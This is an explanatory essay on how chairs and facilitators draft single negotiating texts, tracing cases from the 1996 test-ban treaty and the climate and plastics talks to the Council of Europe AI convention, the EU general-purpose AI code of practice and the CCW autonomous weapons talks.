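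Jaap Ramaker, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the negotiating committee that year. According to the Acronym Institute, ambassadors from countries including Egypt, the United States, Germany, Morocco and Australia took charge of particular subjects. Ramaker began with a group of key issues, starting with on-site inspections. *Unfinished Business*, UNIDIR's history of the talks, recounts that Iran and Australia each proposed a complete treaty, and that Ramaker then issued his own draft. He revised it over the summer.

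The delegations had unequal influence on this text. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France agreed among themselves on important parts of what the treaty would ban and how to verify it. Most other governments could only try to shape the preamble, where India proposed five additions.

On 20 August Ramaker told the conference that his draft was at the very limits of what its members could negotiate, according to a UN press release archived by ScienceBlog (1996). Three days later all five nuclear powers supported the draft and said that more talks would not bring the parties closer, as another release from ScienceBlog (1996) reports. India rejected it because it wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date. India also objected to the requirement that it ratify the treaty before the treaty could enter into force, which it considered an attack on its sovereignty.

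### Getting round a veto

The Law of the Sea conference's rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but the Conference on Disarmament had no such rule, so India was able to block both the treaty's adoption and its transfer to New York. The record of the UN General Assembly's *123rd plenary meeting* (1996) shows this without naming India. One delegate to the Conference on Disarmament argued that members had a duty and a right to pass on the committee's report, but this made no difference under a consensus rule.

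The General Assembly decides by majority vote, and any member can submit a draft resolution. So Australia attached Ramaker's text to a resolution and asked the Assembly to adopt it, with 127 states as co-sponsors. In December 1995 the Assembly had already declared, in a resolution passed without a vote, that it was ready to meet again before its next regular session to endorse a test-ban treaty (ScienceBlog, 1996). It adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against.

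The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, was also adopted by vote after consensus failed, in 2013. Peter Woolcott, an Australian diplomat, presided over the final conference and wrote its last text. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on 28 March. Five days later the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3, while 23 states, including China, India and Russia, abstained.

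Such a vote only adopts the text, and each government still decides whether to join. The manoeuvre therefore works well only against a government whose participation isn't essential to the treaty.

The test-ban treaty shows a drawback of adopting a text over a state's objection. Some governments did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan or Israel stayed free to test. After considering various numbers, lists and waivers, the negotiators agreed that the treaty would enter into force only after 44 named states had ratified it. These states had taken part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. India lost its veto over the wording, but it and each of the other 43 states can still keep the treaty from entering into force by not ratifying it.

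A requirement that all 44 states ratify is hard to meet. If each state had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all would ratify would be only about 10%. Even at 99% each, it would be 64%. In practice the decisions are not independent. Pakistan watches India, for example. This can make ratification by all 44 even less likely, because several states may wait for each other.

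According to ADST (2016), eight of the named states had still not ratified the treaty twenty years after its adoption. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed it, but India, North Korea and Pakistan had not. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty is still not in force, although an international organisation already runs its monitoring stations. The treaty may also have discouraged testing, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea set off nuclear explosions in those first twenty years.

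The Arms Trade Treaty needed ratification by any 50 states, and it entered into force in December 2014, less than two years after the vote. But Russia has not joined, and the United States signed without ratifying and later said it did not intend to ratify. Requiring ratification by named essential states would prevent a treaty from taking effect without them, but it might then never take effect.

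### Copenhagen, Cancún and Paris

UN climate conferences also work by consensus, because governments have never agreed on a voting rule. At Copenhagen in 2009, the Danish hosts prepared a compromise draft in private, and somebody leaked it in the first week. Delegations thought writing the text was their job, and *The management of multilateral negotiations* (Monheim, 2015) found that this "Danish text" damaged trust in the conference president, the Danish climate minister.

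The conference never took a decision on the Danish text. In the last days, about 30 leaders worked on a different compromise, leaving out some 90 other heads of state and government. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled its core in a final meeting that many delegations considered secretive. The Danish prime minister, who had by then taken over as president, called for a vote on the text and then admitted to the whole conference that he did not know "your rules". All the major powers supported the compromise, but several excluded governments objected, and the conference only "took note" of it.

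Mexico hosted the next summit, in Cancún in 2010, and repeatedly promised that there would be "no Mexican text". Its officials visited governments that had felt ignored in Copenhagen, let any party join the small discussion groups, and asked ministers from rich and poor countries to lead consultations together. On the last day the summit's president, Mexican foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, released a compromise text after all, and delegates gave her a standing ovation.

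Bolivia still objected, but Espinosa ruled that there was a consensus, and the other parties accepted this. Monheim calls the ruling "borderline", but it was wrong by the usual definition of consensus. Parties would be unlikely to accept such a ruling from a president who was less popular or faced a more powerful objector.

In October 2015, before the Paris climate summit, the two officials leading the preparatory talks issued a chairs' text that cut the draft to 20 pages. Developing countries complained that their main demands were missing, and delegations put back so much that the draft grew to more than 50 pages. During the second week of the summit, the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, issued a series of shorter drafts and consulted delegations between versions. The conference adopted the last one on 12 December.

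On that final day, American officials noticed that one clause said rich countries "shall" take the lead with targets for cutting their emissions, where they had expected "should". "Shall" could have created a legal duty that needed the Senate's approval. The secretariat treated the word as a drafting mistake and corrected it from the podium. Because everyone was working from one text, changing one word fixed the problem. But Paris was also easier than Copenhagen in one important way, because most governments had already announced their own climate targets and Fabius did not have to write any for them.

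### The plastics texts

In 2022 the UN Environment Assembly called for a treaty on plastic pollution that would address the "full life cycle" of plastic. Governments have argued ever since about whether this includes limits on production. They also never agreed on a voting rule, and left that part of their rules of procedure in brackets.

The talks were meant to end in Busan, South Korea, in December 2024, but they failed. Delegates agreed to continue from a text that the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, had issued near the end of the Busan session. When 183 states met in Geneva on 5 August 2025, four working groups spent the first week adding to that text. One co-chair called the result a "Christmas tree", with brackets even in the titles of articles, according to IISD's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025).

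On 13 August, two days before the talks ended, Vayas closed the working groups and issued a new draft. This seems to have surprised even the groups' co-chairs. The draft had no article on production, made measures on plastic products voluntary and dropped the references to harmful chemicals. Down To Earth's *Global plastics treaty talks hit rock bottom on last day* (2025) reported that more than 80 countries rejected it. IUCN's *Global Plastics Treaty talks hit setback* (2025), a statement by a large conservation body, accepted that a chair may propose text but insisted that the text stay within the mandate.

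The new draft also set back the talks on finance, which had been going fairly well. The working group had just welcomed a simplified text from its own co-chairs as a good basis for detailed negotiation. A veteran delegate told IISD that it was "jarring" to see the chair's version replace it.

Vayas then consulted the regional groups. On 14 August a group of about 15 countries, led by Chile and Japan, worked all day on a package covering production, finance, products and decision-making. One delegate said these were the first really constructive conversations of the session. Vayas issued a revised text at 12:48 the next morning, but Japan said it did not adequately reflect the group's results. He reopened the full meeting at 6:12, announced that no further negotiations were planned, and adjourned it three hours later.

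Governments disagreed about whether they had rejected the texts. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, wanted the official report to say that they had. Tuvalu, Uruguay, India and others answered that the texts had only failed to get consensus. The difference matters because a text that lacked consensus can still be a starting point for the next session. Norway, Senegal and several others saw the second version as an improvement, while Nigeria complained that it contained global caps on production, and Bahrain thought it crossed more red lines than the first.

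In February 2026 delegates elected a new chair, Julio Cordano of Chile (Jennifer D., *Traité plastique*, 2026). Heads of delegation met informally in Nairobi that summer. India opposed caps on plastic production and insisted on consensus (*India Seeks Plastic Pollution Consensus, Safeguards Development Rights*, 2026). Some observers said the closed meetings excluded them (Eco-Business, *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry*).

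Cordano has avoided issuing anything called a treaty text. In August he published an "aid to negotiations", which campaigners thought weakened key measures, according to SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026). He had revised it by early December, and the new version offers options for each side, including language that would exclude either plastic production or only the level of production from the treaty. This makes it something between a single text and a compilation.

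About 100 countries want the plastics treaty to address the growth of plastic production, while the United States and Saudi Arabia oppose any limit on production, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. A legal specialist at the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, told the Associated Press that Cordano's paper "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list". Cordano replied that everybody has to be able to accept the treaty. Formal talks are due to resume in Nairobi in March 2027, and Ocean Conservancy expects delegates to work from his paper, according to its *A Gut Punch*.

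### What researchers have found about chairs

The political scientist Jonas Tallberg has the most developed theory of why chairs matter. In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (2006), he argues that governments tell the chair things they hide from each other, and that the chair controls the timetable, the meeting format and the order of speakers. A chair can use these advantages to find a deal and to tilt it towards the chair's own preferences.

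Tallberg expects the decision rule to limit this power. Under majority voting, a chair can ignore the most extreme governments and choose among many possible deals. Under consensus, fewer deals can pass, so the chair has less room for bias and more difficulty finding any deal. Tallberg (2004) tested the theory on two European Union negotiations, one chaired by Germany and the other by France, and concluded that chairs both helped governments reach agreement and influenced who gained. But the EU is a small group of similar governments that negotiate constantly, and a chair who has ten days with 183 states has few of those advantages.

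In *Chairing a WTO Negotiation* (2005), John Odell, another political scientist, treated chairs as mediators and sorted their tactics into observing, formulating proposals, and manipulating, which includes putting pressure on the parties. He later compared the World Trade Organization's failed meeting in Seattle in 1999 with its successful one in Doha in 2001. Ministers in Seattle received a long draft full of brackets, while those in Doha worked from a much cleaner text that the chair had issued on his own responsibility. Odell thought differences like this helped explain the results, along with changes in the governments' strategies. The attacks of 11 September 2001 had also made governments keener to show they could cooperate.

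Monheim's study of Copenhagen and Cancún used 55 confidential interviews with negotiators, UN officials, organisers and observers. All said the Copenhagen process was not transparent, and 97% called it exclusive. For Cancún, 76% said the process was transparent and 87% said it was inclusive. Monheim argues that countries' interests and relative power changed too little in a year to explain why Copenhagen failed and Cancún succeeded. He gives much of the credit to how Mexico ran the Cancún talks.

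This comparison of Copenhagen and Cancún is good, but it has two problems. The interviewees already knew how both summits had ended, and people tend to remember a successful meeting as a well-run one. Cancún also benefited from Copenhagen. Monheim notes that negotiators in Cancún could build on the previous year's compromise and feared a second failure would end the UN process. The Danish hosts might also have done better with these advantages.

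Studies of other UN bodies also suggest that chairs depend on things they don't control. Blavoukos and Bourantonis compared four cases and traced a chair's success to the mandate, the available resources and constraints such as the decision rule. *The Chair in the UN Context* (2005), an earlier paper with three cases, found that chairs could have a lot of influence, but only when powerful states supported their goals.

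### Chairs choose when to write

The main weakness of all this evidence is that chairs don't issue texts at random. Some wait until they expect a text to succeed, and others issue one because everything else has failed.

Suppose that half of 100 negotiations are nearly finished and have an 80% chance of success, while the other half are stuck and have a 20% chance. Suppose also that a chair's text has no effect on either group's chances. If chairs write texts only for the talks that are nearly finished, 80% of talks with a text succeed, compared with 20% of those without one, and the texts look very effective. If chairs write texts only for the talks that are stuck, the figures are reversed and the texts look harmful.

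Espinosa, whose text was adopted, released it after a year of consultations had shown her what governments would accept. Vayas, whose text was rejected, wrote his with two days left, when the working groups were making little progress. Comparing the two therefore partly compares an easier negotiation with a harder one. Other chairs considered writing a text but never released one because they decided it would fail, and case studies rarely include them. Researchers can avoid these problems by running experiments in which they decide in advance who gets a text, but so far they have mostly used students and software instead of governments.

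### What the successful texts had in common

The table compares the texts. Consensus was the normal rule in every case.

| Text | Drafter | When it appeared | Who had been consulted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade, 1991 | GATT's director-general | A year after the failure in Brussels | Negotiating groups on each subject | Basis of the 1993 agreement |
| Test ban, 1996 | Committee chair | After two years of a compiled text | All delegations, but the nuclear powers had the most influence | India blocked it; the General Assembly adopted it |
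| Copenhagen, 2009 (Danish text) | Host government | Leaked in the first week | A small circle, in private | Abandoned |
| Cancún, 2010 | Host government | Last day | All groups, for a year | Adopted over Bolivia's objection |
| Arms trade, 2013 | Conference president | Last days | All delegations | Three states blocked it; the General Assembly adopted it |
| Paris, 2015 | Host government | Last week, in several versions | All groups, between versions | Adopted |
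| Plastics, 13 August 2025 | Committee chair | Two days before the end | Working groups had been negotiating a different text | No consensus |
| Plastics, 15 August 2025 | Committee chair | Last night | Regional groups and about 15 countries | No consensus |

Delegations usually accepted a text as a basis for agreement if they could see where it came from. The Danish text and the first plastics text of August 2025 seemed to replace work that delegations were doing themselves. So did the October draft before Paris, although its drafters had been running the talks all year. Ramaker also replaced a text that delegations had worked on for two years, but by then most of them agreed that the old text was unusable.

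Whether a text surprises delegates seems to matter more than when they receive it. Dunkel gave governments more than three weeks to read his draft, but the texts in Cancún and Paris passed even though they came at the very end of the talks. By then, delegates in Cancún had spent months discussing the main compromises. In Geneva, by contrast, delegates received the last plastics text in the middle of the night, and most of them had not helped negotiate the package it contained.

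The major powers tolerated every text that succeeded, though some only abstained on the arms trade text. Their support was not enough in Copenhagen, where smaller states blocked a leaders' compromise that every major power backed. Three of the successful texts also needed a way to overcome holdouts, either a vote in the General Assembly or a president willing to ignore an objection. Neither would have helped much in Geneva, where the opponents of production limits included the United States and Saudi Arabia. A treaty adopted over their objections would have left out two of the countries whose production it was meant to limit.

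The second plastics text is the hardest case to explain by the chair's handling. Vayas consulted every regional group, used a small group to build a package and moved the text towards the positions of the countries that had complained. He won some of them over, but the changes made the text worse for the governments that opposed limits on production. Better management would have spared delegates a chaotic night but probably wouldn't have produced a treaty, because no version of the production article seems to have been acceptable to both sides, and nobody had found anything to offer either side for giving way.

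## What happened when chairs drafted rules on AI?

Since 2022, chairs or people in similar roles have drafted an AI treaty for the Council of Europe, a code of practice for AI companies in the European Union (EU), and a UN resolution on AI governance. All three texts were adopted, unlike those drafted by the chairs of the plastics talks. But the treaty grew weaker with each draft and isn't yet in force, an EU law backed the code, and the resolution commits governments to very little.

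### The chair's first drafts

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, set up a committee in 2019 to study whether AI needed a treaty. One option in the committee's 2020 study was a framework convention, a treaty of broad principles that leaves each country a lot of freedom in applying them. According to Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the study argued that detailed rules might be premature, that countries would be more willing to join a framework convention, and that rigid rules could hold back innovation. Wide participation was therefore a reason to keep the treaty general even before drafting began.

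A new committee began negotiating the treaty in 2022, with the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider as chair. Only the 46 members could vote, but observer states such as the United States, Canada and Japan could take part in the talks and join the treaty later.

The first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is dated 30 June 2022 and labelled "Proposal by the Chair". It was fairly strict. It would have banned public authorities from using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, and given people a right to have a human review AI decisions that affected their rights. It would also have required countries to assess risks using a method based on a model in the treaty's appendix.

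Schneider and the secretariat finished the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) the following January. It took account of comments from governments and other observers, and no longer had an article listing banned practices. Delegates received it only days before they met, but they agreed to work from it while keeping their right to object to any part. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023), they also accepted Schneider's proposal to move the risk-assessment method from the treaty to a separate, non-binding document. Schneider had therefore started cutting material from the treaty before most of the bargaining took place.

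### How one article changed

The article on the treaty's scope determines whether the rules apply to private companies and to national security. The table shows how both points changed.

| Version | Private companies | National security and defence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, June 2022 | Covered in the same way as public bodies | Defence excluded; governments could limit some rights for security reasons |
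| Revised zero draft, January 2023 | The same | Defence excluded; governments could limit some rights in the public interest |
| Consolidated draft, July 2023 | Not mentioned in the article on scope | Exceptions to the main principles where a country's existing law and treaties allowed them |
| Draft of December 2023 | Three rival options | Four rival options on security, plus a proposal to exclude defence |
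| Final text, May 2024 | Each country must address the risks but chooses how | Countries need not apply the treaty to protecting national security; defence excluded |

The zero draft of the treaty covered AI "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The United States wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies and let each country decide whether to include its companies, according to *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down*, a June 2023 Euractiv report.

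A month later Schneider issued the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He put an asterisk next to the provisions that he and the secretariat had proposed but the committee had not yet discussed. Most of the important articles had one, including the article on scope, which no longer contained the phrase about public and private actors. The new version covered AI systems that could interfere with human rights, without specifying who developed or used them. One side could read this as covering companies, while the other could say it imposed nothing on them. Schneider was probably looking for words that both could accept, much as Carter's team did with Resolution 242.

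The vague wording didn't settle the dispute. In the version that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December, the article on scope had become a compilation of options. Option A, like Schneider's draft, didn't mention companies. Under Option B, the treaty would apply to public authorities, and governments would take "appropriate steps" about companies. Option C covered everyone in principle but let governments deal with companies "progressively". With three options on companies and four on national security, delegates had twelve possible combinations, and the options also contained bracketed text that they still had to settle.

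The talks then deadlocked at a meeting on 23–26 January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty covered companies. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted companies covered unless a country opted out. The National Law Review describes a Commission proposal to put a time limit on such opt-outs. If a government did nothing, its companies would be outside the treaty under the American plan but inside it under the Commission's.

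The committee found a way round this in March. The final text (Council of Europe, 2024) requires every party to "address risks and impacts" from private companies, and to declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". There is no default. The structure resembles Option B, and the reference to risks and impacts comes from Option C, with the word "progressively" removed. Tommy Koh had used a similar solution for seabed mining, letting each company choose its own payment system.

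The compromise is weaker than it may look. A government can change its declaration at any time. Stoyanova notes that voluntary measures can count as appropriate, according to the treaty's accompanying report, and that it is hard to say exactly how the two choices differ.

The security exception also became broader. Three of the four options in December had limited it to "essential" national security interests, but the final text omits the word. Governments must still respect international law and their own democratic institutions when they rely on the exception.

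### Washington and Brussels

The chair wrote the early drafts, but the United States and the European Commission did most to shape the result. Hoxtell (2025) interviewed people about the talks for *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* and concluded that these two delegations had dominated them.

The Commission was busy with the EU's AI Act and didn't want a treaty that conflicted with it. Its officials deliberately slowed the talks until they got a mandate from EU governments in November 2022, and serious negotiations began only the next spring. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* links the treaty's exceptions for security, defence and policing to the Commission's wish to match the AI Act. The United States is therefore not to blame for every weak clause.

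The United States had no national AI law, though Congress was debating one. President Joe Biden's administration could act only within existing law, so its officials could hardly promise to regulate companies. Hoxtell found that they therefore preferred general principles and a focus on how governments use AI.

Many EU governments also preferred a treaty with many members to a demanding one with few. They gave up little by this, because the AI Act would bind their companies whatever the treaty said. In the terms of the worked example, the EU's no-deal alternative was good enough that it didn't need a strong text. The United States was happy to have no binding rules for companies, so Schneider had little to offer either side in return for a stricter article.

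### Who was in the room?

In September 2022 the committee set up a drafting group limited to potential parties to the treaty. This shut out campaign groups and other observers who had helped with the earlier study. Several of them wrote to Schneider asking to join the group or at least watch it. The *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI* (2023) asked governments to treat the earlier committee's work as a minimum level of protection. Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023) argued that the secrecy broke the committee's own terms of reference.

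Accounts differ on whether the committee agreed to draft in a closed group. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence zero draft* cites a Euractiv report that the United States had asked for the closed group to keep countries' positions private. According to Euractiv, the committee never formally agreed to this, but under American pressure the secretariat recorded it as a decision. The official report says that the committee did decide. The committee upheld the arrangement in January 2023, although four member countries argued for letting observers follow the drafting more closely.

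Schneider's defence was reasonable. He said the full committee, including observers, would meet before and after each drafting session, receive the new wording with reasons for the changes, and suggest wording of its own. He also said that delegates needed to be able to take positions without being quoted in public. Carter had kept the press out of Camp David for much the same reason, and Stoyanova points out that the Council of Europe has kept governments' negotiating positions secret since the 1960s.

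But secrecy makes a chair's text harder to judge. In 2025 Stoyanova asked for the governments' positions, and the secretariat answered that they were not public. Outsiders can see that a right disappeared between two drafts, but they can't tell who wanted it removed or whether anyone got something in return.

Observers in the drafting group might have embarrassed some governments into keeping more of the early text, but they would have had no vote. Five countries were threatening not to sign, and that threat probably weakened the article on companies more than the exclusion of observers did.

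### Did weaker wording bring in more countries?

Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that the treaty's concrete level of protection had fallen. The biggest changes came in Schneider's July 2023 draft, which removed the direct coverage of companies and most of the specific rights, such as access to records about how an AI system was used. That draft kept a right to know that one is dealing with an AI system, but the final text replaced it with a duty on governments. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

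Stoyanova doesn't think general wording always means weak obligations. The treaty doesn't list high-risk systems as the AI Act does, but courts may use the treaty's principles to interpret human rights law, including for harm caused by companies. That could make the treaty stronger over time, though it depends on judges.

The main defence of the treaty is that the concessions kept important countries in. Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, describes the worry about losing the support of the United States, Canada and Japan. Foreign ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and Agence Europe's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on regulating AI* quotes the Council's secretary general on the need for a standard supported "by states in different continents". All five countries that had threatened not to sign the treaty signed it within nine months of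 its adoption.

The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026. Fifteen are among the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, and the EU signed as a bloc. The others are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay.

Ratification has been much slower. The treaty enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced, but it isn't a member of the organisation. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists no other ratification up to mid-June, and there is no sign of one since, so the treaty still needs four more, including at least three from members. The countries that demanded concessions signed the treaty after getting them, but more than two years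 after it opened for signature, none of them has committed to carrying it out.

The same entry records what governments have chosen to do about companies. Norway and the EU declared that they would apply the treaty's principles to them, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. The United States can put off choosing until it ratifies, which it may never do. So far, the governments that have promised most are those that wanted or already had such rules.

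The treaty would do little about frontier AI even if it were in force. It mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it would not normally apply to a company training a new model. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and was not designed to limit dangerous capabilities.

China took no part in the negotiations, which made some points easier to settle. The July draft included a bracketed passage condemning unnamed states for using AI for repression, and the final preamble still opposes such uses. China would probably have objected to both. Hoxtell reports that some US officials saw the treaty as a tool in their contest with China. Yet democracies that broadly agreed about human rights almost failed to agree on how to treat companies. An agreement on frontier AI would have to deal with companies too, and if China were a party, the governments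 would share fewer assumptions.

### When the parties are companies

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is written for companies and explains how they can meet duties that the AI Act states briefly. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task. The Act requires companies that offer them in Europe to document them and respect copyright. Companies with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

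The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for his work on deep learning. About 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics, campaign groups and copyright holders, commented on three drafts, dated November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The chairs wrote the final version, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

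This process was closer to the one-text procedure than the Council of Europe's talks were. The chairs were not selling a product or representing a country, they kept control of the wording, and they asked for criticism instead of rival drafts. The participants did not have to reach consensus, since each company could sign or refuse the final code and none could stop the others from signing.

The safety chapter became shorter and narrower. The third draft had 16 safety commitments, and the final code has ten, partly because the chairs merged some of them. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies would have to assess. By the third draft, the chairs had moved it to a list of risks that companies only had to consider. In the final version, companies must always assess four risks:

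- help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

Other parts stayed demanding. Companies must normally have independent evaluators test their most powerful models, with some exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. They must also send a first report of a serious incident within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. Governments have not agreed on anything this specific in an AI treaty. The reporting rule resembles the incident clause that the two imaginary governments argued about earlier.

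By the start of August 2025, more than 20 companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers had signed.

Companies had good reason to sign a voluntary code. The Act's duties applied from August 2025 whether they signed or not, and signing gave them an accepted way to show compliance. A company that refused would have to convince the Commission another way. From August 2026, the Act let the Commission fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever was higher. If the chairs had failed to produce an adequate code, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

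Without a deal, the companies would therefore have faced regulation with less guidance, or rules that someone else had written. This gave them a reason to improve the chairs' draft instead of blocking it. Governments negotiating a treaty face no comparable law, so one that rejects a chair's text usually carries on as before, as the United States did with seabed mining.

The code also shows what can go wrong when only some commenters can sign. Campaign groups and academics could criticise the drafts, but the code needed signatures from companies. The companies also had separate workshops with the chairs, which campaign groups complained about. The chairs probably didn't pay equal attention to everyone. That may help explain why discrimination, which mattered most to groups that couldn't sign, lost its place on the list while the risks that worried safety researchers kept theirs. But the chairs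 may also have decided that discrimination was a different kind of problem, which other parts of the AI Act already covered.

### A UN text with few obligations

China did take part in the UN's talks. In September 2024, governments had agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain became co-facilitators, a role much like a chair's. They prepared a draft, consulted governments on it and revised it several times.

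The UN General Assembly adopted the chairs' resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution created a panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI each year. Their reports are supposed to be relevant to policy without telling governments what to do. The resolution also planned meetings of the dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It did not require any government to test a model, report an incident or accept an inspection.

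The co-facilitators still had to settle issues such as how to choose the experts and how to balance regions. But a government that disliked the result could ignore the panel's reports and send a junior official to the dialogue, so it gave up very little by letting the resolution pass. Even so, the Assembly had to vote to appoint the panel's members in February 2026 because the United States objected.

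These cases don't show that co-facilitators could get limits on frontier AI through the UN in the same way. Of the three texts, the one backed by the most governments has the lightest obligations, and the one with the most detailed obligations relied on a law that already bound the companies. Three cases can't establish a rule, but this is what one would expect if drafting helps parties find a deal only when they already want one.

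The panel's reports could still help a later drafter. Governments might use them as the seabed negotiators used the MIT cost model, for example to agree on which AI capabilities are dangerous before discussing what to do about them. That would require the main AI powers to trust the panel, and the American objection suggests that the United States may not.

All three texts leave out military AI. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons separately, in talks where any one of them can block a decision.

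## What do the autonomous weapons talks show about consensus?

From 2024 to 2026, a Dutch chair wrote and revised a single text on autonomous weapons, and in September 2026 the governments in the talks accepted the final version by consensus. Eleven weeks later, they could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The chair's text helped governments with very different views agree on wording, but probably only because the wording didn't bind them.

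### A forum where anyone can say no

An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack a target by itself. Governments discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. The convention contains general provisions, and its five protocols contain the rules on particular weapons.

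The CCW has 128 parties, including all the major military powers, according to *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing by Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They last adopted one in 2003.

Experts began meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014, and the parties set up a formal group two years later. In 2023 they told this group to write "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Delegates could therefore draft rules without deciding whether the rules would be binding. This made it easier for opponents of a treaty to take part, but it postponed the question that divided governments most.

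### The rolling text

In den Bosch introduced his rolling text at the group's second session in 2024. He based it on governments' proposals and called it his "best guess" at what the elements could look like. Delegates from Australia, Brazil, the Philippines and Switzerland helped him gather comments, and he issued new versions as the talks went on. Because he controlled the wording, his rolling text was also a single negotiating text.

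The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. For other autonomous weapons, it called for measures such as limits on how long and over what area they operate, and on how many attacks they make on their own. Much of this applied existing law to a new technology.

Delegates argued most about how much control people must keep. The December 2025 version called for this:

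> context-appropriate human judgement and control

At the group's final session, which began on 31 August 2026, the chair suggested this instead:

> control and human judgement

In the first phrase, both the judgement and the control have to be human. In the second, "human" applies only to judgement, and the chair dealt with context in a separate paragraph.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, records the delegates' reasons. Israel's delegate feared that the old phrase suggested people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. Portugal's delegate had objected that control must be human, but Britain's delegate argued that control by a person is only one of several kinds that may be needed. The Greek and Canadian delegates preferred the old phrase but could accept the new one because the rest of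 the paragraph explained what people had to do.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, took a middle position. It said people must control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily the weapon itself. Singapore's delegate explained that the difference matters because an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming attack, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully.

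The new phrase remained in the final report, but governments did not all agree on what it required. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant human control. This ambiguity resembles the one over Resolution 242 at Camp David, and it could cause similar trouble if two countries disagree about whether a particular weapon is lawful.

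The chair settled another dispute by deleting a paragraph that said states "shall" refrain from making or transferring autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully. According to another United Nations transcript, he explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but kept working from the text. Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package.

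The group adopted its report by consensus the next day. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) credits the report with affirming the need for human control and judgement, but says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the report. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The deadline helped produce agreement, but it also gave the least willing governments an opportunity to demand cuts.

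### How many governments backed the text?

In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement in which 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. That November, a *Working paper* (2025) submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland on behalf of 44 states called the text a "sufficient basis for negotiations". By the end of 2025, 46 states had taken this position, and by 4 September 2026, 76 had, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by researchers linked to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW, a majority of the convention's 128 parties.

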